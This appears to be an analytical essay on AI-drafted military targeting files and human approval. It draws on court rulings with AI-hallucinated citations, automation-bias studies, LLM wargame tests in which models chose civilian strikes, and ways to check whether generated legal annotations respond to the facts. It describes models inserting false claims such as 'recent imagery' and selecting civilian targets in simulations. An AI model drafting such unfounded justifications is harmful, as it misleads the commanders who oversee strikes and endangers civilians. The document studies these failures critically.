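In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings containing AI errors and then withdrew them. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. MeriTalk reports that the order named people who were not parties, misquoted statutory text and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the case. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy.

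In letters to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and Neals (2025) blamed "human error". Both said that an early draft was mistakenly put on the public docket without the usual review. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that both judges had signed the rulings, and neither judge explained in his letter how an unreviewed draft came to be signed. A judge might have signed without reading the draft, or read it and missed the errors, or staff might have added an electronic signature. In the last case, the judge might never have authorised the order. Wingate accepted that it was a judge's job to ensure the veracity of the cases cited, but accepting responsibility afterwards does not establish what his signature meant when the order was issued.

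Wingate had earlier called the mistakes "clerical", and explained in the letter that this meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error in the core reasoning or the final judgment. The same explanation would be a poor defence for a commander who hadn't confirmed the "recent imagery", because the case for striking the workshop depends on what the building is used for now.

In two Georgia cases, the faulty text came from lawyers outside the judge's office. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial court had relied on cases that did not exist. A lawyer had apparently prepared the order, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to do this. The Georgia Supreme Court also vacated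 the order in Payne's case and barred the lawyers on both sides from preparing the new one. In both cases the trial judge's signature had made the order the court's own, but the appeals judges would not uphold an order that relied on false authorities.

Judges have responded by adding more checks before they sign. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with a printout of each cited case attached. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) covers proposed orders as well as briefs, so the lawyer has to vouch for the citations before the judge authorises anything. California has a similar rule for police officers who use AI to draft reports. An army could likewise require the officer who forwards a target package to certify that they have opened each source behind it.

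Errors in a target package could not come to light the way these did. The rulings were public, lawyers with a reason to look for mistakes read them, and anyone with a legal database can discover that a case is fictitious. Wingate replaced the Mississippi order three days after issuing it, once the defendants had asked for a correction. The New Jersey opinion stood for about three weeks before defence counsel wrote to the court. Only people with the right clearance can open the workshop imagery, and a commander who learns of an error days after a strike can't undo the strike.

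### Foreclosure affidavits

After the US housing crash of 2008, mortgage companies went to court to repossess very large numbers of homes. They could often win without a trial by filing an affidavit in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month without personally checking much of what he swore to. Journalists called the practice "robo-signing". In 2012 five large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion over this and other abuses.

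The signers usually had their employers' authority, and many of the borrowers had stopped paying. But the signers falsely claimed to know the facts they were swearing to. A court accepts an affidavit as evidence because a person with knowledge has sworn to it, so an affidavit could be false in this respect even when every figure in it was correct.

The reported pace of US strikes on Iran also comes to roughly 10,000 targets a month, though many approvers will have shared the work. But a commander who approves a strike does not swear to anything, and nobody expects the commander to have personal knowledge of a satellite image, so approving the workshop file on the staff's word is not a lie.

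The closer match to Stephan is someone lower down, such as the imagery analyst who releases an entry or the judge advocate who initials an annotation. If they put their names to a model's text without checking it, the file contains claims to knowledge that nobody has. A commander who relies on them is then following the practice of completed staff work, but the staff haven't done the study that makes relying on them sensible.

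The mortgage companies could also fix the problem in a way that targeting staff often can't. The amount a borrower owed was in the company's records, so an employee could look it up and sign a proper affidavit. But perhaps nobody on the targeting staff knows whether mechanics are still repairing launchers at the workshop. An analyst who checks everything available will still have only one source and one old picture, and can vouch only for that evidence.

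## Does a commander who approves a fluent draft still make the judgment?

To make the judgment about the workshop, the commander has to understand the main facts and know how old they are, weigh the expected deaths against what the strike would achieve, and be able to refuse. The commander doesn't have to write the file or look at the satellite image. If the commander asks the imagery analyst how old the image is, learns that it was taken 14 months ago, and still thinks stopping the repairs is worth two lives, the judgment is the commander's even if a model wrote the whole file.

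A commander can make one part of the judgment and miss another. Someone who reads "recent imagery confirms no civilian use" and then thinks hard about proportionality has weighed the deaths, but with a false belief about the evidence. Someone else may know the imagery's date but accept the draft's "not excessive" without weighing the deaths. A commander who has time only to look for legal defects can't really refuse on other grounds. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, points out that in British targeting doctrine the legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law, while a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out at all. A lawful strike on the workshop could still turn the clinic's neighbours against the force, and a legal basis drafted by a model does not settle whether the strike is worth that.

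The relevant experiments tested doctors, law students, cadets and members of the public, but none tested serving commanders on strike files drafted by a language model.

### Spotting a false sentence

Much of the evidence on people who approve machine-drafted records comes from medicine. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that is not there. A clinician who signs such a note has usually met the patient and can check the note against memory. The commander has never seen the workshop, and the draft's worst faults are that it omits the date of the image and the request for a new one.

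*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes a task in which AI improved human review. Sixty-six law students checked debt-collection cases for default judgment, which a court can grant when the person sued never responds. They had up to ten minutes per case to check seven legal requirements in files averaging 55 pages. Students who saw an AI system's recommendations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked alone. One of the largest gains, from 78% to 88% accuracy, was in checking the date of the last payment and whether the debt was too old to sue over, and the workshop file needs much the same kind of check.

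The software's design probably mattered. It first copied out passages relevant to a requirement, discarded any it could not find in the original filings, and then wrote a recommendation. Students could open the page each quotation came from. They still accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the system's mistakes. A targeting tool built this way could put the image's record, with its date, beside the sentence about imagery. It would help less with proportionality, because none of the seven requirements involved weighing one thing against another.

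In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90% of them agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Their task was close to the commander's, because they had to decide whether a finished text could go out. But they reviewed only AI drafts, so the result does not establish that they would have caught more mistakes in a colleague's writing.

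There is better evidence that people miss errors in machine drafts than that fluent writing is the reason. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts without knowing the source changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, though the AI abstracts may simply have needed fewer changes. They also felt more confident in their edits when an abstract read smoothly, whoever had written it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes people defer more, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

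### Training, experience and time pressure

An officer might object that doctors answering routine messages are a poor guide to people who train for life-and-death decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives this objection some support. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer.

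In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Both groups rejected good advice in about 45% of all trials, so the cadets were no better at accepting it. An army that worries only about officers deferring to an algorithm may therefore overlook those who ignore its correct warnings.

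Of the participants in these studies, the cadets are the most like commanders, but their task was very different. They looked at the aircraft and committed to an answer before receiving any advice, whereas a commander who opens a finished file usually has no earlier answer to defend. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but even a well-tested tool can be wrong about this workshop.

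Training may not explain the cadets' result. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had earlier run the experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, the sample from which the 702 come. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those with more knowledge were better calibrated. In the later comparison, being at West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice, but a person's background in AI did not. Something else about the cadets may be responsible, such as their other military training or the kind of person the academy admits.

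Training did not fully protect physicians from a language model's errors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes, or more than twelve minutes per case. All had received 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult model advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their adjusted scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of colleagues with error-free advice. Use of the model was optional, but about 70% of the physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

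Experience seems to work in a similar way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A colonel with twenty years in targeting would probably do better than a new captain, but there is no reason to expect the colonel to be immune to the same error.

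Most of these studies lack the time pressure of war. Shaw and Nave, who use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains that the researchers had secretly programmed a chatbot to give either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that accuracy dropped to roughly 31% with wrong advice. In a second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Good advice partly made up for the lost time, while bad advice lowered accuracy with or without the limit. Bad advice still lowered accuracy when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback.

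Members of the public solving puzzles had less at stake than a commander does. But they had all the information they needed to find the right answer, whereas the model's draft does not give the age of the workshop image.

### How a draft affects the weighing

A writing assistant can influence the judge advocate differently from the commander, because it can make suggestions while the judge advocate is still working out what to think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an assistant that offers opinionated text at the cursor shift from drawing ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the assistant's. A judge advocate who works like this may substantially improve the paragraph on proportionality without asking what would make two deaths too many.

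Suggestions of this kind can also change the writer's opinion. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held that view. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people's attitudes also moved towards the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and few people realise that a chatbot is influencing them.

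As with these issues, nobody can look up the answer to a proportionality question. If the harm was judged not excessive in most of the approved files a targeting tool draws on, the tool will tend to suggest that judgment again, even if nobody deliberately biased it. However, the people in these experiments were writing about public controversies, and the researchers measured their attitudes straight after the task. A lawyer with years of practice and a professional duty to give independent advice may well be influenced less.

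People can absorb a view from a draft without feeling that the text is theirs. Draxler and colleagues described one version of this, the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people did not feel they owned text an AI had written for them but still presented themselves as its author. A commander who felt this way would sign the drafted reasons, and perhaps come to believe them, without seeing them as their own conclusion to defend or withdraw.

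Refusal depends partly on being willing to say "I don't know". The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* covers an experiment with a model that the researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. People's willingness to admit ignorance was 44% without AI and 3% with the model's advice, and paying them for accuracy raised it only to 8%. Because the model was chosen for its errors, these numbers don't carry over to a good targeting tool. But nobody knows whether mechanics still repair launchers at the workshop, and a draft that supplies an answer makes it harder to say so.

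### Minutes per file

Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that Maven helped to pick and prioritise around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran. It adds that about 20 people can now do target identification that needed 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those 20 identify targets and do not approve strikes, and the number of approving officers is not in these accounts. The time available for each file therefore has to be worked out for several possible numbers:

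minutes per file = approvers × minutes each spends on files ÷ number of files

Suppose every target has its own file, one officer approves each file, all the approvals happen within the same 24 hours, and each approver works a 12-hour shift.

| Approvers | Time per file if the whole shift goes on files | Time per file if half the shift does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 5 | 3.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
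| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |

Worledge and colleagues report that court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case, while the researchers' own assistants needed 14.1 minutes to apply the full guidelines. The court had rejected none of the requests for default judgment in a sample, although six had defects that should have stopped them. Five approvers would have slightly less time to review each strike than those staff have for each debt case.

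The least realistic assumption is that commanders gave all 1,000 approvals on the day. Staff prepare files for deliberate targeting long before they need them, and the United States chose when this campaign began. If commanders had already approved 800 of the targets, five approvers would have had 18 minutes for each of the other 200. But preparing files in advance creates the workshop's problem, since imagery that was fresh when an analyst first opened the folder may be out of date by the day of the strike. Someone has to check the old files again that day. Looking up the date of the newest evidence in 800 files, at one minute each, would take just over 13 hours, a long shift for one analyst, and getting new imagery would take far longer.

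Averages also hide the difference between easy and hard cases. A commander can approve a strike on an isolated radar station in seconds and spend half an hour on a workshop near a clinic. This is a good use of limited time, as long as someone can tell which cases are hard. The model's draft makes the workshop look easy because it reports that recent imagery has already resolved the question of civilian use.

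### Procedures for keeping the judgment human

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If so, the approval has to include a step that makes the commander think. Published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation, so the Australian Army article in The Cove offers draft procedures for units to adapt.

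The article's spoken exchange between operator and commander would probably not catch the old intelligence in the workshop file. The article suggests warning flags for data of unknown origin, data from a partner and models that have recently changed. None covers old intelligence, so the operator could correctly report no flags. A unit could easily add a flag for evidence older than, say, 30 days. For urgent strikes, the article allows a shorter exchange and a checklist for the commander to sign, which leaves even less room for a follow-up question.

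After the question about evidence independent of the AI, the legal officer's script has four more: whether the proportionality assessment holds against the collateral damage estimate, where the recommendation's data came from, whether Australia's own rules of engagement authorise the strike, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise, or six per question, which is enough to read the script aloud but hardly enough to find anything out. The last question is still worth asking because it lets the commander voice a doubt that is missing from the draft, and for the workshop the obvious one is how old the picture is.

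The value of a second officer on high-risk strikes depends on what that officer reads. If two reviewers each miss two-thirds of faulty drafts, as the doctors did, and their misses are independent, both will miss about 44%. But each faulty draft in that simulation got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, so some mistakes are hard for nearly everyone to catch. Two officers who read the same sentence about recent imagery are likely to make the same mistake. The second officer would be more useful reading the source entries instead of the draft. The threshold for high risk also matters, since a strike with two expected deaths might fall below it.

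An army could also require the approving commander to write the proportionality reasons personally. This would directly address the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, which a spoken checklist barely covers, and restore some of the thinking that drafting used to require. But at four minutes each, reasons for 1,000 strikes would take 67 hours of commanders' time, so the rule would have to apply only where staff expect civilian deaths or a protected site is nearby.

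Writing personal reasons can become a ritual as easily as a spoken exchange can. By the fiftieth strike, the commander may be writing "advantage outweighs expected harm" every time. The Cove's article partly anticipates this problem, warning that an institution can establish that an operator followed the procedure without finding out whether they were still thinking clearly.

This will certainly happen to some procedures, but others resist it better. "Confidence 0.94, acknowledged" fits any target, whereas a date or a reason specific to one building does not. Checklists can also help. The law students without AI rejected more defective cases than the court had, and Worledge and colleagues think that an explicit list of requirements may have helped, along with the extra time. An army can test a procedure by planting false sentences in exercise files, as the medical researchers did, and counting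 how many get through with and without the procedure.

The rule on personal reasons would fail for the workshop if it were applied carelessly. The commander would read the draft and then write that recent imagery confirms no civilian use and that two deaths are not excessive, but both the false claim and the conclusion would have come from the model.

The rule works better if the commander writes their reasons before reading the draft's, and has to give the date of the newest evidence that the target is military. The draft does not contain that date, so the commander has to ask for it. The imagery analyst says the picture is 14 months old and neither confirms nor rules out launchers. The intelligence analyst has one source. The commander might then write, "I would accept two deaths to stop launcher repairs for several weeks. I do not know that there are still repairs to stop." After writing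 the second sentence, the commander will probably want to know whether an aircraft is free to take another look.

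## How do legal annotations turn into stock phrases, and do models make it worse?

A judge advocate with a queue of files is tempted to reuse stock wording, just like the commander who writes "advantage outweighs expected harm" for the fiftieth time. The legal annotation for the workshop might then use language that would fit a bridge or a barracks equally well: "Valid military objective. Expected collateral damage not excessive in relation to anticipated military advantage. No legal objection."

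### Why lawyers reuse wording

Standard wording is quick to write and makes exceptions easier for the reader to spot. A commander who has seen "no legal objection" a hundred times will notice "no legal objection if new imagery confirms military use". Lawyers also have a good reason to stay close to the language of article 51, because a judge advocate who called the losses "acceptable" would be replacing the legal test with a looser one.

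The phrase stops carrying information when the lawyer would have written it whatever the facts were. This can be put as a ratio:

weight of the phrase = chance of writing it when the harm is not excessive ÷ chance of writing it when the harm is excessive

Suppose a careful lawyer writes "not excessive" in 98% of the cases where it is true and 20% of the cases where it is false. The phrase is then 4.9 times as likely when it is true, so a commander who thought the odds were even should now put them at about five to one that the strike is proportionate. If a careless lawyer writes the same phrase in 98% of the cases where it is true and 96% of the cases where it is false, the ratio is 1.02 and the commander learns almost nothing.

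Repetition alone doesn't show whether lawyers reviewed each strike carefully. Judge advocates may talk commanders out of bad strikes early on, so those files never reach the final set. A thousand identical annotations could therefore all come from careful reviews. To tell careful review from rote approval, an inspector needs cases in which the facts should have led to different wording.

### The files from Iraq and Syria

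Armies rarely publish legal annotations, so the best evidence comes from the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths. Khan (2021), reporting for the New York Times, used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of these assessments, which cover airstrikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Staff wrote them after the strikes, but drew on the target packages and sometimes commented on whether a strike had been lawful.

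None of the 1,311 contains a finding of wrongdoing. This is weak evidence that wrongdoing was rare, because investigators visited the site of a strike in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. Reviewers with so little chance of discovering wrongdoing would usually report none whether or not it had occurred.

Analysts commonly reported "no civilian presence" before strikes, sometimes based on video scans as short as 11 seconds. Families asleep indoors during Ramadan, or gathered in one house for safety, did not appear on the video, so analysts would have reported the same thing whether a house was empty or full.

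Khan and the law professor Oona Hathaway later examined the files for a law review article, *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), which describes an allegation about a former firehouse in Tabqa, Syria. The military announced that it had reviewed the available information and the strike video and had "insufficient evidence" of harm to civilians, but its internal assessment recorded that there was no footage of the firehouse strike. Another allegation was that a strike in al-Bab had killed 12 civilians. The assessing officer found three strikes in the area, but had neither video nor chat logs for them and recommended closing the case. Readers of the public statements could not tell whether investigators had reviewed evidence and found no sign of civilian harm, or had no evidence to review.

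The passage most like a legal annotation is about a strike in West Mosul in March 2016. Surveillance video taken before the strike showed ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site. Staff classed them as passing through and decided that striking at night would reduce the danger to them. At the validation meeting, one participant objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead. The military later accepted a report that ten children had died, and the Times counted 21 dead civilians from one family. The assessment nevertheless concluded that the coalition had "fully complied" with the law of war and had done more than the law required.

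This might be correct, because the law judges a decision by what people knew when they made it. But someone had told the staff that the children probably lived there. The conclusion does not explain why they were entitled to reject that warning, and the same wording would have fit just as well if nobody had objected.

Captain Bill Urban, the spokesman for US Central Command, told the Times that an honest mistake, made with the best available information, is not in itself a reason for discipline. Some reviewers also wrote much more specific reasons. After a November 2016 strike on a vehicle in Mosul, one wrote a comment too specific to reuse in many other files. The reviewer noted that staff had saved their less destructive weapons for later targets, and wrote that this broke no legal requirement but should not be the main factor when a commander assesses proportionality.

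### Twenty seconds per target

Reviewing a target can become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) repeats the figure and puts the number of targets on the list at 37,000. If the officer's account is accurate, this check would have approved any man on the list as a target, whatever he had done.

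The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a decision if other analysts had already spent days on it, so the dispute is largely about whether that earlier work was done. The officers spoke anonymously, and without the review logs, outsiders cannot establish how common such quick checks were.

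People have approved strikes by formula without using language models. Lavender is not a language model, and the US files predate the use of such models in targeting.

### Legal advice given aloud

A judge advocate could object that an annotation only records that advice was given. The lawyer sits with the targeting staff, asks the imagery analyst awkward questions and suggests a smaller weapon. By the time anyone writes "no legal objection", the lawyer has already given the advice in conversation, perhaps over several days. Writing longer annotations would take the lawyer away from the people who need advice.

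This is a good defence if the lawyer was there and the conversation took place. If the judge advocate has asked about the workshop imagery and the commander has heard that it is 14 months old, a short annotation doesn't harm the decision. The defence also fits how US forces worked in their recent campaigns against armed groups, when legal advisers were part of the targeting cells and checked estimates of civilian harm.

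Modirzadeh, in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (2025), describes a group of US military lawyers who are preparing for large-scale combat against a power such as China, in which they expect that a lawyer often won't be present. They think two decades of counterterrorism taught officers to confuse cautious policy with law. For example, officers came to expect a lawyer to review each target and several independent sources to confirm its identity. These lawyers accept the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but want commanders to apply them quickly and in their minimal form.

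In an article that Modirzadeh discusses, three military authors imagine a Major Casey who has to decide whether to strike apartment buildings that probably contain weapons. Casey can't reach a judge advocate, and communications with the division's command post have been down for four hours. Casey mentally runs through the principles of the law of war, concludes that the civilian deaths would not be excessive, and still hesitates. The three authors want to train officers out of this hesitation. Modirzadeh points out that others may see it as the last chance for moral and legal reflection.

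The lawyers planning for such a war are right that no army can put a judge advocate beside every officer who might order a strike. But their plans also undermine the defence of short annotations. If no lawyer has advised Casey aloud, "no legal objection" doesn't record any advice. A drafting tool would be a tempting substitute, because it could give Casey a page of legal reasons in seconds.

### Numbers in place of reasons

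Staff can also replace reasoning with a number. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that militaries have been moving from judgments expressed in words towards thresholds and statistical predictions. The main example is the casualty cut-off value, the former US limit on the expected deaths a commander could approve. AI tools could extend this shift by producing more estimates, faster. Commanders may then anchor on the first figure they see and adjust too little when they learn more. They may also lose the ability to weigh harm against advantage because they seldom practise it.

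Suppose the annotation on the workshop were "expected deaths 2, limit 5". This is more informative than "not excessive" in one way, because it depends on the facts. For a daytime strike, the figure would be nine, and everyone could see that it was over the limit. But the annotation covers only the harm side of the comparison, so it would be the same whether the mechanics repaired thirty launchers a month or one a year.

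Dorsey discusses what the law requires and how people tend to think, but does not measure how often commanders reason this way. Dorsey also accepts that AI tools can sometimes help protect civilians. A number may prompt more thought than a phrase, since a commander who sees "9" might ask who the nine are.

### How generated prose hides the formula

An inspector who finds the same nine words in 940 of 1,000 files knows that something may be wrong. Language models take away this clue. Asked for a legal basis for striking the workshop, a model might write:

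"The workshop repairs launchers used in the enemy's rocket attacks. A clinic stands 90 metres away, but striking at night reduces expected deaths from nine to two. This loss is not excessive given that the strike would stop launcher repairs for several weeks."

The model may have written "not excessive" mainly because most of the annotations it drew on ended that way, even though the figures all come from the file and the paragraph reads as though someone had compared two lives with several weeks of repairs. With other figures, the same paragraph could justify reducing expected deaths from thirty to eleven. The annotation on the next target will mention a bridge and a school, so a search for repeated wording will find nothing, even though the conclusion is the same.

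Language models have not necessarily made careless review more common, since a judge advocate who pastes in a stock phrase may have considered the target just as little as one who uses generated text. But if an army tells its lawyers to avoid boilerplate and checks whether annotations mention the particulars of the target, generated text will easily pass. A better inspector would compare the arguments instead of the wording, and could use another model to help.

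### What the tests of models cover

Some evidence on how models choose targets comes from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three models. In each conflict, a single model played six invented countries over 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

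Drinkall used four metrics. Two count the strikes on civilian and on dual-use targets in each simulation. The other two use a fixed number of deaths for each type of target, averaged from three real attacks, such as 5 for a bridge on a supply route and 210 for a hospital. The third metric averages these values over all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose, and the fourth averages the highest value from each simulation.

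| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Deaths per strike averaged 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models did not differ significantly in how often they struck dual-use targets, and only LLaMA and Gemini differed significantly from each other in the number of civilian strikes.

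These models are now old, and offering them so many strikes may have encouraged them to attack. The experiment also had no human players for comparison. More importantly for legal annotations, Drinkall tested which targets the models chose, not how well they could draft or assess a legal justification. Drinkall collected the models' written reasons for their choices for later research but did not analyse them. It would be useful to know, for instance, how a model justified a strike on a refugee camp, and whether a tired reviewer would have accepted its reasons.

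According to Shoker and Dorsey, the leading AI companies' standard safety tests don't cover international law or military decision support. They argue that testers should examine the whole setup, including the data, the operators and the time pressure, because a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly in a targeting cell.

### Software that asks for the missing fact

A drafting tool could also make boilerplate less common. Before it produced the words "not excessive", it could require staff to enter the date of the newest evidence of military use, the clinic's opening hours, and how long launcher repairs would stop. A few lines of ordinary code would be enough to warn that the workshop imagery is 14 months old. A language model could do subtler checks, such as flagging a sentence that uses "confirms" but relies on a single old picture. It could also list the facts that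 would change the legal conclusion if they were wrong, which a judge advocate with forty files rarely has time to do for each one.

The Pentagon has reported that an AI assistant called AskSage reduced the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that saving time does not by itself protect civilians better. The effect on civilians would depend on whether staff used the time to check each file more thoroughly or to get through more files. The Pentagon civilian protection centre behind the assistant shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, so fewer specialists remain to follow up what such a tool finds.

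Warnings don't help if staff can proceed despite them. In March 2017 US forces struck two buildings in Tabqa that they believed to be Islamic State headquarters. Khan reports that the military's own review found the intelligence on each building came from a single report that was months old, a situation very similar to that of the workshop. The intelligence package on the first building included a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence to corroborate the judgment that only Islamic State used it. Analysts had one minute of video of that building. US forces attacked anyway, and at least ten civilians died in Tabqa.

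A model that flagged the weak evidence would only have repeated what an analyst had already written. To do more, the flag would have had to block the legal annotation until a named officer obtained newer evidence or explained why the strike could not wait.

### Changing one fact

There is a direct way to find out whether an annotation depends on the facts. An inspector takes a file, changes one fact, leaves everything else alone, and asks for a new annotation. The inspector then checks whether the reasoning has changed and whether the conclusion has. For the workshop, the changes might be these:

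| Change to the file | What a reasoned annotation would do | Sign of a formula |
|---|---|---|
| The imagery is two days old and shows a launcher in the yard. | Treat the evidence of military use as much stronger and drop the request for new imagery. | It refers to "recent imagery" both before and after the change. |
| The clinic keeps patients overnight, and expected deaths at night rise from two to nine. | Weigh nine deaths and reconsider the timing, since night is no longer safer than day. | It mentions the patients but still recommends a night strike to "limit civilian harm". |
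| Another workshop could take over the repairs within two days. | Ask whether such a small advantage justifies two deaths. | It replaces "several weeks" with "two days" and keeps "not excessive". |
| The only source withdraws the claim about launchers. | Conclude that there is no adequate evidence of a military objective. | It refers to the workshop's "potential military use" and finds no legal objection. |
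| The workshop's roof is green, not grey. | Stay the same. | It reaches a different conclusion. |

Unlike a stock phrase, which repeats both the reasoning and the conclusion, generated prose may give different reasoning every time and still reach the same conclusion. An inspector who checks only whether the annotation mentions the overnight patients will therefore wrongly pass the model.

An unchanged conclusion can be correct. A competent lawyer might think that stopping the repairs justifies nine deaths as well as two, although the lawyer should then explain the decision more fully. The withdrawn source is a clearer test, because no competent lawyer would approve the strike after losing the only evidence that the workshop is a military target. A model's wording varies by chance, so the inspector should generate perhaps twenty drafts from each version of the file. If 19 of 20 drafts report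 no legal objection before the source withdraws the claim and 18 of 20 report none afterwards, the legal conclusion hardly depends on the evidence.

The inspector should make the change in the database rather than in the request to the model. In the workshop file, the search tool dropped the date before the model started writing. The model might respond well to the words "14 months old" in a laboratory test but write "recent imagery" every time in practice because it never receives the date.

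A drafting tool is easier to check this way than a judge advocate, because software can annotate a thousand altered files overnight, whereas a lawyer who sees the workshop twice will remember it. An army would have to give different versions of the file to different lawyers. It should still do so, because if the lawyers approve the strike just as often without the source, their annotations are no better than the model's. Even when a tool does well, the test shows only that its text responds to the facts, not that anyone weighed the deaths before approving the strike.

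Hathaway and Khan describe how, in early 2017, US planners were about to strike a house that they believed Islamic State fighters used only for sleeping when someone spotted three children on the roof. The file went back to the targeting team. By the next day, staff had added the children to the casualty worksheet and reclassified the house as a weapons factory, a more valuable target that could justify the strike despite the children and without review by a higher authority.

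The strike went ahead. The Times later found that it had killed twelve civilians, and found no evidence of an Islamic State target at the site, though the group had a sleeping place across the street. New intelligence about weapons may have arrived overnight. But an inspector who checked only whether the file mentioned the children would have found that it did. To see how the conclusion had stayed the same, the inspector would have needed to compare both versions of the whole file and notice that the target had also changed.

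## What must a commander have known for signing a faulty justification to be a crime?

Suppose the commander approves the strike relying on the draft, and it turns out that the mechanics had gone back to repairing buses a year earlier. The strike kills two civilians, as the staff had forecast. The legal basis in the file was wrong, but signing a wrong legal basis is not in itself a war crime. Whether the commander has committed one depends largely on the mental element, meaning the knowledge, intent or recklessness that the crime requires.

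The rules on attack require less than that. A force breaks article 57 of Additional Protocol I if it fails to take a feasible step to check a target, even if the commander honestly believed that the target was military. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the specific person or object to attack. Anyone who relied on the draft's "recent imagery" skipped the assessment of reliability. The strike may well have been unlawful, and the state may have to answer for it, but to convict the commander, a prosecutor must prove the commander's own state of mind.

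### The crimes in the Rome Statute

The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lists three war crimes that could fit a strike like this in a war between states.

| Article | The crime | What the commander must have intended or known |
|---|---|---|
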